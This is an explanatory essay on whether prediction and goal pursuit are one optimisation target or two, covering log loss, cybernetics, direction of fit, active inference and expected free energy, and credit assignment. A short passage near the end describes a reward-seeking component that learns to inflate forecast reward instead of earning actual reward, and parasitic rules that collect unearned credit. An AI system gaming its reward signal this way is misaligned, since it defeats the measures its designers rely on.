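# Prediction and goal pursuit: one optimisation target or two?

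## What a predictor and a goal-seeker each optimise

Predictive learning means adjusting a model so that it gives higher probability to what is then observed, as weather services do when they tune their forecasts against each day's rain. Goal pursuit means choosing actions because of the outcomes the agent expects them to cause, as when someone walks to the shop for milk. People and other animals do both, but philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether they are separate activities or two descriptions of the same activity.

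The dispute is partly mathematical. Each activity has an optimisation target, a quantity that the system adjusts itself to raise or lower. For a predictor, the target is a score for how well its model fits the data, and there always seems to be more to predict. For a goal-seeker, it is often the gap between the current state and the one the goal-seeker wants, which cannot shrink below zero. Prediction therefore appears to have no bound while goal pursuit has one, but whether this difference holds depends on exactly what each target measures.

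### Scoring a forecast

A bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster states a probability of heads before each toss. Under log loss, the penalty for each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. For a forecaster who says 70%, the penalty is 0.515 bits when the coin lands heads and 1.737 bits when it lands tails, an average of 0.881 bits per toss.

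No forecaster of this coin can average less. The figure of 0.881 bits is the coin's entropy, the average log loss that even a perfect forecaster of a random source must pay. A forecaster who says 50% pays exactly 1 bit on every toss. The extra 0.119 bits is the KL divergence between the coin's true probabilities and the forecast, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two match. In general:

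average log loss = entropy of the source + KL divergence of the forecast from the source

The entropy depends on the coin alone. Only the KL divergence responds to anything the forecaster does.

This rule penalises overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who says 90% averages a penalty of 1.103 bits, worse than one who says 50%, and a forecaster who says 100% receives an infinite penalty the first time the coin lands tails. This happens because, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains, the penalty grows very large as the probability assigned to the actual outcome gets small.

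Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Many natural-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. On the bent coin, an honest forecast of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42, and a dishonest forecast of 100% only 0.30. Every proper rule has its own entropy, which is the perfect forecaster's expected score, and its own divergence, which is how far a forecast's expected score is above that. For log loss, the divergence is the KL divergence.

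Log loss also measures compression. A good forecast allows a short code, because common outcomes can have short code words. A thousand tosses of the bent coin take about 881 bits to store with a code built on the right forecast, and 1,000 bits with a code built on a forecast of 50%. Researchers who study text therefore often say "code length" where others say "log loss".

### Goal error, utility and reward

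A thermostat is the standard example of a goal-seeker. Its set point is the temperature it is meant to hold, say 20 degrees. Its goal error is the distance between the room's current temperature and the set point, so the error is 3 degrees whether the room is at 17 or 23. The thermostat also needs the sign of the difference to switch the heating on or off, but the goal error is never negative.

The classic statement of this idea is a short essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which aimed to make purpose respectable in science again without supposing that future events cause present ones. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by an error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, but a clock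 does not, because its movement tends toward no final condition. The correction has to oppose the error, which is called negative feedback, and it has to be well damped. Otherwise the system overshoots, corrects too hard and swings ever wider. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay's theory of goals grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when the shell arrived. The device was not a success. Although the theory began with a predictor, the essay treats prediction as optional for purposeful behaviour. It counts an amoeba that merely follows the source it reacts to as purposeful, along with a cat that runs to where the mouse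 is going to be.

Goal error suits goals with a definite end state. Decision theorists use a more general measure, expected utility. They give each possible outcome a number called its utility, multiply it by the probability that a given action leads to that outcome, and add up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. A bet worth 60 units of utility if the bent coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected utility of 42, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to a sure 40. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every outcome's utility changes no choice.

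The thermostat is a special case in which utility equals minus the goal error, so the highest possible utility is zero. The general theory doesn't require utility to have a highest value. For example, if someone's utility rises with every pound they earn, it has no upper limit.

Reinforcement learning is the main way engineers build goal-seekers that improve with practice. The system learns by trial and error which actions lead to more reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, describes reinforcement learning in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) as taking the stream of sensations, actions and rewards that makes up a life and changing the actions to increase the rewards. Rewards, too, may or may not have a ceiling. A robot that loses a point for every second it spends in a maze can't score above zero, but one that gains a point for every parcel it delivers can keep gaining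 points for as long as it runs.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers also distinguish predictions from goals by what should change when mind and world disagree. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could be identical, but if both say butter and the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote down.

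A belief resembles the detective's record. It has a mind-to-world direction of fit, which means that the way to fix a mismatch is to change the mind. A desire resembles the shopping list and has a world-to-mind direction of fit, so the way to fix a mismatch is to change the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with believing and hoping with desiring, so on the usual classification a forecast is belief-like.

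This picture is hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the opposite content, whereas a desire tends to last and disposes the person to change things. Sobel and Copp (2001) give counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. An experienced driver sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road but still correctly believes that the road is dry. Requiring the perception to convince the driver would make the definition circular, because a convincing perception already contains a belief. Some desires also behave as the definition says beliefs should. For example, a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win when it starts losing.

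These objections seriously weaken direction of fit as a definition of belief and desire in people, but they are less of a problem when it is used to describe an optimiser. An engineer can see which quantities a learning procedure changes in response to a mismatch, and which it holds fixed, without first deciding what a belief is.

### Three things "without a bound" can mean

The contrast between prediction as an endless task and a goal error that stops at zero conflates three things: the range of the score, the supply of things to predict, and whether the best score can be reached.

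The range of the score depends on the kind of data. Coin tosses, letters and whole numbers are discrete, which means their possible outcomes are separate and none can have a probability above 1. Log loss on discrete data is therefore never negative, and its average cannot fall below the entropy. The average loss minus the entropy is the KL divergence, which is never negative. The thermostat has the same kind of bound, so the literal contrast between an unbounded predictor and a bounded goal-seeker is false for discrete data.

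In practice, though, a thermostat can measure its goal error directly by comparing the thermometer with the dial. A forecaster whose loss averages 0.90 bits a toss on an unfamiliar coin cannot tell from that figure how much of the loss is avoidable. The forecast may be slightly wrong for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, or exactly right for a coin a little closer to fair.

For continuous quantities such as lengths, however, the score has no highest value. A forecaster of a length spreads probability over a range, and the score is the logarithm of the density, meaning the probability per unit of length, which can exceed 1. A forecast spread evenly over one metre has a density of 1 per metre and scores 0 bits. A forecast spread evenly over one millimetre has a density of 1,000 per metre and scores about 10 bits. Every further narrowing raises the score as long as the true value stays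 inside the range.

Machine-learning researchers have run into this problem with digital images, which store brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, while many models treat it as continuous. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) point out that such a model can score arbitrarily high, even on images it has never seen, by putting ever thinner and taller spikes of density on the whole numbers. The usual fix is to add a random amount between 0 and 1 to each value. A thin spike then misses most of the data, and the misses lower the score more than the hits raise it. *Flow++* (2019) explains why this works. The average log density on the noisy data can never exceed the score of a corresponding discrete model on the original whole numbers, and that score has an upper limit. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*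 (2025) calls the added noise standard practice.

So the score can grow without limit only when the data allow unlimited precision. If a measured length carries random noise of fixed size, the best average log density is finite, and each halving of the noise raises it by one bit. A score of zero has no special meaning here either, since switching from metres to millimetres shifts every score by about 10 bits. The KL divergence does not change with the units, and its minimum is still zero.

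The intuition that there is always more has better support when it concerns the supply of things to predict. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure this supply by predictive information, the number of bits the past of a data stream gives about its future. As the observed past gets longer, this quantity can level off, grow with the logarithm of the length, or grow faster, as a power of the length.

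They illustrate the three cases with simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, so each chain can be read as a string of ones and zeros. In the first chain, every magnet influences its neighbour with the same fixed strength. The last magnet then holds all the information relevant to predicting the next one, so a longer record adds nothing. In the second chain, the strength changes every 400,000 magnets, so an observer has to keep estimating its current value, and predictive information grows logarithmically with the length of the record. In the third chain, the magnets also influence one another at a distance, so there are many strengths to estimate. A longer record reveals ever weaker ones, and predictive information grows as a power law.

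The bent coin shows that predictive information can grow without limit while the forecaster's score stays bounded. Suppose the forecaster starts without knowing the coin's bias. With one unknown number to learn, predictive information grows as half the logarithm of the number of tosses. Leaving aside a constant, that is roughly 5 bits after a thousand tosses and 10 bits after a million. But after a thousand tosses, the forecaster's average score on the next toss exceeds the entropy by less than a thousandth of a bit, and this excess keeps shrinking towards zero. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns. The thousand tosses contain about 881 bits, almost none of which help predict later tosses.

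English text may be a richer source. Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a passage, and took the results to suggest that context beyond about 100 characters hardly helps. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models instead of people. On a large collection of web pages, the code length per character was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. Poetry was harder to predict, and its code length did seem to level off. Code length gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the text, and Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the differences between genres come from the writing or from what the models had read in training. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) suggests that the decline is slow because a long passage keeps reducing the reader's uncertainty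 about the grammar that produced it.

Even so, an endless supply of work does not distinguish prediction from goal pursuit. Predictive information is a property of the data, and some data streams contain only a finite amount. Once you know the phase of a perfectly regular signal, there is nothing left to learn about it. Goals can also supply endless work, as when changing weather keeps creating temperature errors for a thermostat to correct.

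On the coin of unknown bias, a predictor can get as close as you like to the best score but, in general, never reaches it. A predictor meant to handle every sequence faces a more basic limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence, that is, every sequence some program could print. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its forecast for the next digit. The program's output is computable, and the predictor is wrong about every digit of it. For any given complexity limit, there is a predictor that can learn every computable sequence up to that limit, but when the limit is high, the predictor must itself be very complex.

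A goal-seeker can also have an optimum it cannot reach. A thermostat with a weak heater will not warm a room to 20 degrees in January, but the minimum of its goal error is still zero.

### Who can change the data

If the bound does not separate prediction from goal pursuit, the difference may lie in what each one adjusts, as with the shopping list. A predictor may fit data that it cannot affect. An astronomer who forecasts an eclipse, for example, can adjust only the forecast. A goal-seeker changes what it will observe, as when a thermostat turns on the heating and later reads 20 degrees.

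Sutton relies on this difference in the interview with Patel, who suggests that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). "That's not a goal," Sutton answers. "It doesn't change the world." Patel concedes that it is not a goal about the external world. Sutton's point is sound for a model in training on a fixed text, where the model's prediction does not affect the next word. It is weaker for forecasts that people act on, such as a central bank's inflation forecast, which can change inflation.

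A forecaster who can influence the coin can achieve a lower loss than one who can't. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the forecaster can't change it, a forecast of 70% gives the lowest possible average loss, 0.881 bits per toss, which is the coin's entropy. If the forecaster can bend the coin until it always lands heads, the same forecast loses only 0.515 bits per toss, and raising the forecast to 100% reduces the loss to zero.

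There are four competing views of how prediction relates to goal pursuit. Active inference is the theory that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between the senses and a model of their hidden causes. Its supporters hold that a goal is a prediction that the agent acts to make true instead of revising. Others hold that beliefs and desires need separate objectives, because a good forecast of an outcome is not a reason to bring it about. A third view, based on the thermostat, treats goal pursuit as error control that needs no prediction. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, for example, describes organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. The fourth view is that, with suitable definitions, one can mathematically rewrite each objective in the form of the other.

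## The view that a goal is a prediction the agent will not revise

On the first of the four views, to want something is to predict it and act to make the prediction true instead of revising it. An animal that expects to be warm and finds itself cold can either give up the expectation or move into the sun. If it never gives up the expectation, it will move into the sun whenever it is cold, and anyone watching will say that it wants to be warm.

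The most developed version of this view is active inference, the work of neuroscientist Karl Friston and many collaborators. Philosophers such as Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark have defended it as part of predictive processing, the wider theory that the mind works by predicting its sensory input. To make these predictions, the brain uses a generative model, which assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the observations they would produce.

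### How a prediction moves an arm

Each layer of the generative model sends the layer below it a prediction of that lower layer's activity. The lower layer compares the prediction with what it receives and sends the difference, the prediction error, back up. Suppose you enter a dim hallway and mistake a coat on a hook for a person. The guess "person" leads to a prediction of a face and, at a lower layer, of the edges and shadows a face would produce. Errors come back from where the face should be, and the guess changes to "coat". On this theory, perception means revising predictions until the errors are small.

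Reaching for a cup works the other way round. Vance describes the steps in *Action Prevents Error* before criticising them. The intention to reach is a prediction high in the hierarchy. Lower layers turn it into increasingly detailed predictions of proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving. They predict the signals that would arrive if the hand were already moving towards the cup. Because the hand is still on the table, those signals do not arrive, and motor neurons in the spinal cord send the mismatch to the muscles as an error signal. The muscles respond by reflex, much as a leg kicks when a doctor taps the knee, and the arm moves along the predicted path until no error remains.

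*Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* describes such a prediction as a "set point" for the reflexes, like the one on a thermostat. In the rival theory, optimal control, the motor cortex sends commands, and the brain must work backwards from the movement it wants to the commands that would produce it. *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* (Limanowski, Adams and colleagues, 2024) explains that active inference leaves this job to the spinal reflexes, so the brain only has to predict what the movement will feel like.

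Some anatomy fits this view. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, point out that the fibres running down from the motor cortex resemble the connections from higher visual areas back to lower ones. Both start in deep layers of the cortex, spread widely and reach cells with the same type of receptor. This similarity makes sense if both pathways carry predictions, but would be odd if the motor fibres carried commands. It is suggestive, although anatomy alone cannot show whether a signal is a prediction or a command.

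*Reflections on agranular architecture* distinguishes perceptual predictions, which change to accommodate errors, from proprioceptive predictions, which reflexes make come true. It suggests calling the signals that descend to the muscles "intentions" rather than "commands". The theory therefore keeps intentions but explains them as predictions that the body fulfils. Its main attraction is that it needs few assumptions. According to Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, the same theory covers action and perception, with no need to add goals, rewards or utility functions from outside.

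### A room at 17 degrees

Perception and action both reduce free energy. Free energy is the log loss of the sensory input plus the KL divergence between the agent's guess about the hidden causes and the best guess it could make from the same evidence. The divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the log loss. Perception reduces the divergence by improving the guess, while action reduces the log loss by changing the sensory input.

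Suppose an agent expects a room to be at 21 degrees and its thermometer reads 17. The agent should revise its estimate to the average of the two temperatures, weighted by their precisions. Precision is one divided by variance, so a precision of 1 means a typical error of one degree, and a precision of 99 means a typical error of about a tenth of a degree. If both precisions are 1, the new estimate is 19. If the expectation has a precision of 99 and the thermometer a precision of 1, the new estimate is (99 × 21 + 1 × 17) / 100, or 20.96.

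When the errors follow a bell curve, free energy is a sum of squares, apart from a constant:

free energy = ½ × prior precision × (estimate − 21)² + ½ × sensory precision × (reading − estimate)²

The prior precision is the precision of the expectation. Before the agent revises anything, its estimate is 21, the first term is zero, and the second is ½ × 1 × 16 = 8.

| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Revised estimate | Free energy before revision | After revision | After heating to 21 |
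|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 20.96 | 8 | 7.92 | 0 |

Changing the estimate removes half of the free energy with equal precisions, but only 1% with the confident expectation. The remaining 7.92 is the log loss of the reading, again apart from a constant. The agent cannot reduce it by changing the estimate further, so it has to turn on the heating.

*Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) uses the same scheme in its simulations, where the estimate and the action both keep changing in whichever direction lowers free energy. In the room example, the pressure to act is the sensory precision multiplied by the gap between the reading and the estimate. This pressure is 2 when the precisions are equal and 3.96 when the expectation is confident, so the confident agent has almost twice the pressure to heat the room.

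Both agents end up at 21 degrees if they can heat the room, because free energy reaches zero only when the expectation, the estimate and the reading all agree. The precisions affect what each agent believes before then and how strongly the error drives it to act, but 21 degrees is a goal because the expectation never changes.

High precision alone cannot guarantee that an agent will keep a prediction. Suppose the heating is broken and the agent learns in the ordinary way, so that each revised estimate becomes its next expectation. After 99 independent readings of 17, the expectation that began with a precision of 99 has fallen to 19 degrees. Enough evidence will change any confident prediction that is updated this way, so a lasting goal needs a prediction that evidence cannot change.

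### Values as fixed predictions

Bodily needs are the best candidates for such predictions. If the brain always predicts a certain level of blood sugar and cannot learn to predict a lower one, eating is the only way to remove the error when the level drops. Philosophers have used this idea to explain why an agent that minimises prediction error does not stay in a dark room. Vance accepts that this explanation works for systems with inflexible targets but objects that most goals are flexible. For example, someone who reaches for a cup and sees that it is empty will change the plan halfway.

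Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, extends the idea from bodily needs to human values in general. Worley proposes that the brain is a hierarchy of feedback systems, each of which works to minimise its error in predicting its own input. A system produces a positive signal when its error is small and a negative one when it is large, and people call the feelings of these signals "good" and "bad". This would explain why people find familiar things comforting, feel a loss when those things change, and find unpredictable people creepy. Worley suspects that much of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, revises its predictions freely. Other parts have predictions that evolution fixed because they helped animals survive.

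The proposal has trouble explaining why people enjoy a good joke, which is unpredictable, and dislike solitary confinement, which is very predictable. Worley answers that some systems predict a certain amount of surprise and produce restlessness when there is too little. That may be true, but with enough freedom to choose the fixed predictions, the theory could fit any pattern of likes and dislikes, and the explanation would then come entirely from that choice.

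The word "prediction" also fits poorly here. When sugar was scarce, animals evolved an appetite for it whose strength depended on what helped them survive and reproduce. That appetite was never an accurate forecast of how much sugar they would get. Worley has conceded that "prediction" in the proposal often means "set point", which brings the proposal close to Yin's view of organisms as feedback systems that control their own inputs.

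### The agent that misjudges the temperature

The room example also shows a problem with using precision to drive action. The more firmly the agent expects 21 degrees, the harder it works to reach that temperature, but the less it notices that the room is still colder. The confident agent believes the room is at 20.96 degrees when it is really at 17. A reflex that responds to the raw error will still turn on the heating, but any decision that relies on the estimate will go wrong. For example, the agent will not fetch a blanket, and it will badly underestimate how long the heating must run.

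Hohwy raised a related puzzle in 2013, in a passage that Vance quotes. If a brain predicts that an arm is moving but senses that it is still, the brain could correct the prediction instead of moving the arm, since "it could realize that it is not actually in that state." Hohwy suggested that the predictions behind action are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what the arm would feel like if it moved. Vance replies that such a prediction can be true while the arm is still, so it produces no error for movement to remove.

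Clark (2016) says that the brain predicts a state that is not yet actual, such as the arm being up. Vance thinks this describes the theory correctly. But any false prediction is about something that is not actual, including the prediction of a face on the coat hook. Clark's description therefore can't explain why some prediction errors lead to movement and others to a change of mind.

Defenders of active inference mainly give a different answer, which is that the brain turns down the precision of its senses while it moves. Brown and colleagues argue that this has to happen, because otherwise the evidence that the arm is still would outweigh the prediction that it is moving. They connect it with sensory attenuation, in which sensations people cause themselves feel weaker. For example, people find it almost impossible to tickle themselves. In a laboratory test, volunteers feel a force and then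 try to reproduce it. They press harder when they push directly on themselves than when they use a robot to apply the force, which suggests that they underestimate the force they produce.

Brown and colleagues reproduced these results almost exactly in a simulation. When they removed the attenuation and made the simulated agent's other expectations more precise to compensate, it judged the force correctly but wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing against it. Similarly, patients with schizophrenia match the force more accurately than other people do, and some believe that someone else controls their movements.

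In an older explanation, the brain predicts the sensation from a copy of its own motor command, and the sensation feels weak because the resulting error is small. Brown and colleagues reply that touches an experimenter applies during a movement, or up to 400 milliseconds before it begins, also feel weaker. A copy of the command could not predict those touches. So there is good evidence that people misjudge sensations while they move, roughly as the theory requires.

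Lowering the precision of all sensory signals would weaken the action too. In the room, if the expectation has a precision of 1 and the thermometer's precision falls to 0.01, the estimate is again 20.96, but the push towards the heating drops from 3.96 to about 0.04. The attenuation therefore has to be selective. *A Duet for one* proposes that the brain raises the precision of the errors that go out to the muscles and lowers the precision of those that would update its beliefs. The reflexes then get a strong signal, and the brain keeps its belief that the arm is moving.

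The selective version explains the start of a short movement well, but Vance doubts that it can explain the rest. People correct a reach while making it, so the brain needs accurate information about where the arm is. In active inference, the same pathways carry the prediction of the arm's desired position and the estimate of its actual one. They would have to switch rapidly between the two, and it is unclear how the brain would keep track of the desired path in the meantime. Vance also describes patients who can still move their limbs even though nerve damage has removed all proprioceptive experience of them. This is hard to explain if movement works by removing a proprioceptive error. Vance's alternative keeps predictive processing, but the brain sends ordinary motor commands, which prevent errors before they arise.

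Goals that take a long time to reach are even harder for this view to explain. A couple may save for ten years to buy a house. They do not believe during those years that they already own it, and they would save badly if they did. To pursue such a goal, an agent must represent the state it wants separately from the state it is in, and keep both representations accurate.

### Ranking plans by expected free energy

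Later versions of active inference represent goals and predictions separately. Limanowski and colleagues contrast two problems that face a quarterback in American football: guiding the muscles through a throw, and choosing which play to attempt. The reflex theory covers the first. For the second, the agent imagines several plans, predicts what it would observe under each, and scores them by expected free energy, where lower is better.

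The score depends on a desire distribution, a probability distribution that gives more weight to outcomes the agent prefers. Active inference papers usually call it the agent's "prior preferences". The score has two common forms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

expected free energy = −(information gain) − (expected log preference)

Risk is the KL divergence between the distribution of observations the agent predicts under a plan and its desire distribution. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty the agent would still have about its observations if it knew the hidden state, so it is high where the senses are unreliable. Information gain is the amount the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. Expected log preference is the average log probability that the desire distribution assigns to the observations the agent predicts.

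For example, suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold. The desire distribution assigns 80% probability to a thermometer reading of "warm" and 20% to "cold". The agent can read the thermometer with the light on, when the reading is always right, or in the dark, when it is no better than a coin flip. Neither plan changes the room's temperature, and the agent expects each reading half the time under both plans.

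| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Expected log preference | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.322 bits | 0 | 1 bit | −1.322 bits | 0.322 bits |
| In the dark | 0.322 bits | 1 bit | 0 | −1.322 bits | 1.322 bits |

Both forms give the same totals, and the agent turns on the light. An agent that cared only about its preferred reading would be indifferent to doing so. Supporters of active inference value having a single score that covers both pursuing a goal and finding things out.

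The score makes an agent curious only if its actions affect how much it can learn. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, discusses a large class of simple models in which they do not. If every relation is linear, the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, and actions only add to the state, then every plan brings the same information gain, and only the goal affects which plan scores best. For example, a thermometer with fixed noise is as informative at 17 degrees as at 21.

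Corva restores curiosity by letting the sensor's noise depend on the state. In one example, the agent can stay at position 0, where the noise variance is 1, or move to position 2, where it is 5. Staying gives the agent about 0.55 nats of information, and moving gives it about 0.17 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a constant variance of 1, the two actions would be equally informative. Walking closer to a sign to read it is an everyday example of the same effect.

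### Whether the formulas agree

If goals are predictions, the score for plans should follow from the free energy that governs perception. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 examine whether it does, and whether the different versions of the score agree.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of expected free energy in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The two forms above are equal. The other two measure risk by the hidden states the agent expects to reach instead of by its observations. They equal each other but can be higher than the first two, so they may rank plans differently.

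These results assume that the agent's preferences use the same sensor as its predictions, which limits what it can consistently prefer. Suppose the thermometer is right only 60% of the time, and the agent wants it to read "warm" 80% of the time. Even in a room that is certainly warm, it would read "warm" only 60% of the time, so no preference about the room can produce the preferred readings. Solving the equations anyway gives a warm room a "probability" of 2 and a cold room one of −1. Champion and colleagues stress that working programs avoid this problem if they define preferences over states alone or over readings alone. They also report a more troubling finding, that only two of the four formulas follow from the version that measures risk over states, which has a derivation in the literature. All four can be recovered from the version that measures risk over observations, but that version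 has no rigorous derivation so far.

Kenny points out that the standard expected free energy is not, despite its name, the expected value of any free energy. Deriving it as one requires two approximations, and if both held exactly, observations would carry no information about hidden states. The information gain that makes the quantity attractive would then be zero. Kenny proposes replacing expected free energy with a single KL divergence, minimised for both perception and action, which would still unify the two as the theory was meant to.

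*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) shows that turning the score into a proper free energy cancels the ambiguity term and leaves only risk. In the thermometer example, both plans would then score 0.322 bits, and the agent would have no reason to turn on the light.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, restore the agent's curiosity by adding "epistemic priors" to the generative model, extra terms that make plans with informative observations more probable. Minimising ordinary free energy on the enlarged model then minimises the expected free energy of plans, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In tests on three simulated environments, the added terms were enough to make agents seek information. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) rewrites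 the same objective, without approximation, as ordinary free energy with entropy corrections, and finds that the objective needs a further correction to produce proper planning.

Nuijten and colleagues also describe a known fault of planners that treat a goal as something they have already observed. Such planners tend to assume good luck. For example, a planner that takes for granted that it will be rich may infer that its lottery ticket will win. As with the agent in the cold room, the goal distorts a belief that should depend only on evidence. Other researchers have corrected this fault by building in the fact that an agent cannot control chance.

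The mathematics therefore supports a weaker claim than the original. Free energy can describe planning, but only after a designer has added preferences and, in most versions, a separate term for curiosity. Critics say this reintroduces desires. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, themselves describe the theory as keeping beliefs and desires separate.

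### Goals as models of how the world should be

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a looser idea from predictive processing. He suggests thinking of a goal as the same type of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo's agent therefore has two models of the same kind, whereas in the account of the cup one model has to represent both the desired and the actual position of the arm. The agent can know that the room is at 17 degrees while its goal-model represents it at 21. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

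Ngo writes that utility functions "are global but shallow whereas goal-models are local but deep." A utility function covers every possible state of the world but usually scores them on simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. A goal-model describes one desired state in detail. An architect with a great cathedral in mind knows how its parts should fit together, but might be unable to score every other possible cathedral, or to choose between a 30% chance of one and a 60% chance of another. Ngo thinks such judgements are often the wrong thing to ask of an architect, who keeps moving towards a single ideal.

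Because the goal and the belief are the same kind of object, it also makes sense to ask how far apart they are and whether the gap is shrinking. A utility function alone does not define this distance. A guided rocket, for example, keeps checking whether it is on course and correcting its path, without working out how bad each possible miss would be.

Ngo says that goal-models work best when the agent is close to the goal. The head of a company can steer it from day to day with a goal-model, but a school student who hopes to run a company someday must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. Goal-models do not provide a way to compare those probabilities, so they look more like a supplement to utility functions than a replacement.

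Ngo tentatively answers that people make even these choices by steering their own identity. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" picks goals and plans that fit this description and avoids evidence against it. This is ordinary self-deception, and it resembles the misjudged temperature in that a belief, here about oneself, resists correction while guiding action. A reader of the post asked what makes people prefer some of these self-fulfilling prophecies to others. The reply was that new identities fit earlier ones and that the earliest grew out of whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded, which implies that reward determines which predictions a person refuses to revise.

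## The view that beliefs and desires need separate objectives

If reward determines which predictions a person refuses to revise, an account of wanting has to include both reward and prediction. Supporters of the second view go further, holding that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state and that improving both requires more than one score.

The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and its modern form is the Humean theory of motivation. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe a belief as how much weight someone gives a proposition in their picture of the world, and a desire as how much they prefer it to be true. According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Humeans think that only desires move people to act and that no set of beliefs amounts to a desire. "Desire" here includes approval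 and a sense of duty as well as hunger and thirst.

For example, two neighbours may both be 90% sure it will rain tomorrow. One grows vegetables and hopes for rain, while the other is getting married outdoors and hopes it stays dry. Log loss can score their shared forecast once the weather is known, but the weather can't show that either neighbour's hope was mistaken.

### Learning to predict and learning to act

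Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argues for separate objectives because the two kinds of learning use feedback differently. Credit assignment is the problem of using feedback about how well you are doing to improve what you do. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that this is easy for a predictor and hard for an agent.

Suppose a forecaster says that a bent coin has a 70% chance of heads, and it lands tails. The forecaster knows which forecast to correct and in which direction, and can also use the result to score every alternative forecast. A forecast of 60% would have had a penalty of 1.32 bits instead of 1.74. Demski describes this as getting gradients "for free", a gradient being the direction in which a small change improves the score. A predictor can also be short-sighted, because it can correct each forecast without considering how that forecast affected later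 events.

When a shopkeeper earns £100,000 in a quarter, the decision that mattered most may have been to sign a lease two years earlier. The shopkeeper also doesn't know what a different decision would have earned, so it isn't clear whether £100,000 is a good result.

Many reinforcement learning systems learn two things at once. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to forecast the total reward still to come, and the actor learns which actions to take. If the critic's forecast rises after an action, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, even if the reward is twenty steps away. The critic gets its gradients directly from its prediction errors, and it supplies the gradients that the actor lacks. On this account, an agent has to learn to predict something before it can learn to act well.

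Demski doesn't much like this conclusion, because an agent that tries to maximise both utility and accuracy looks like two agents, and a single agent would be more elegant. But merging them is risky. In an early AI design that Demski discusses, useful rules passed part of their credit back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules then built up credit by activating useful ones without contributing anything. Similarly, if the part of a system that seeks reward can influence the forecasts, it may learn to raise the forecast reward instead of the actual reward.

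The claim that prediction must come first has exceptions. Evolution improves behaviour without forecasting anything, because selection acts directly on how many offspring each genome produces, and many genomes compete at once. An animal can't learn this way within its own lifetime, because the process depends on animals dying.

Policy gradient methods are a more serious exception. They strengthen the actions that came before a reward in proportion to its size. Suppose a left button pays 4 points and a right button pays 6, and the system starts by pressing each half the time. It strengthens both actions, but strengthens pressing the right button 50% more, so it gradually presses that button more often. It needs no estimate of whether 4 points is a good result. Demski originally objected that such methods need the same situations to recur many times so that the undeserved credit cancels out.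 In a later discussion, Demski accepted that a version in which credit fades with time is a plausible counterexample.

So the argument does not prove that every agent must learn to predict first, but the case for separate objectives still holds. The button-presser has no model of the world, but it still needs the points, and the points do not measure the accuracy of anything.

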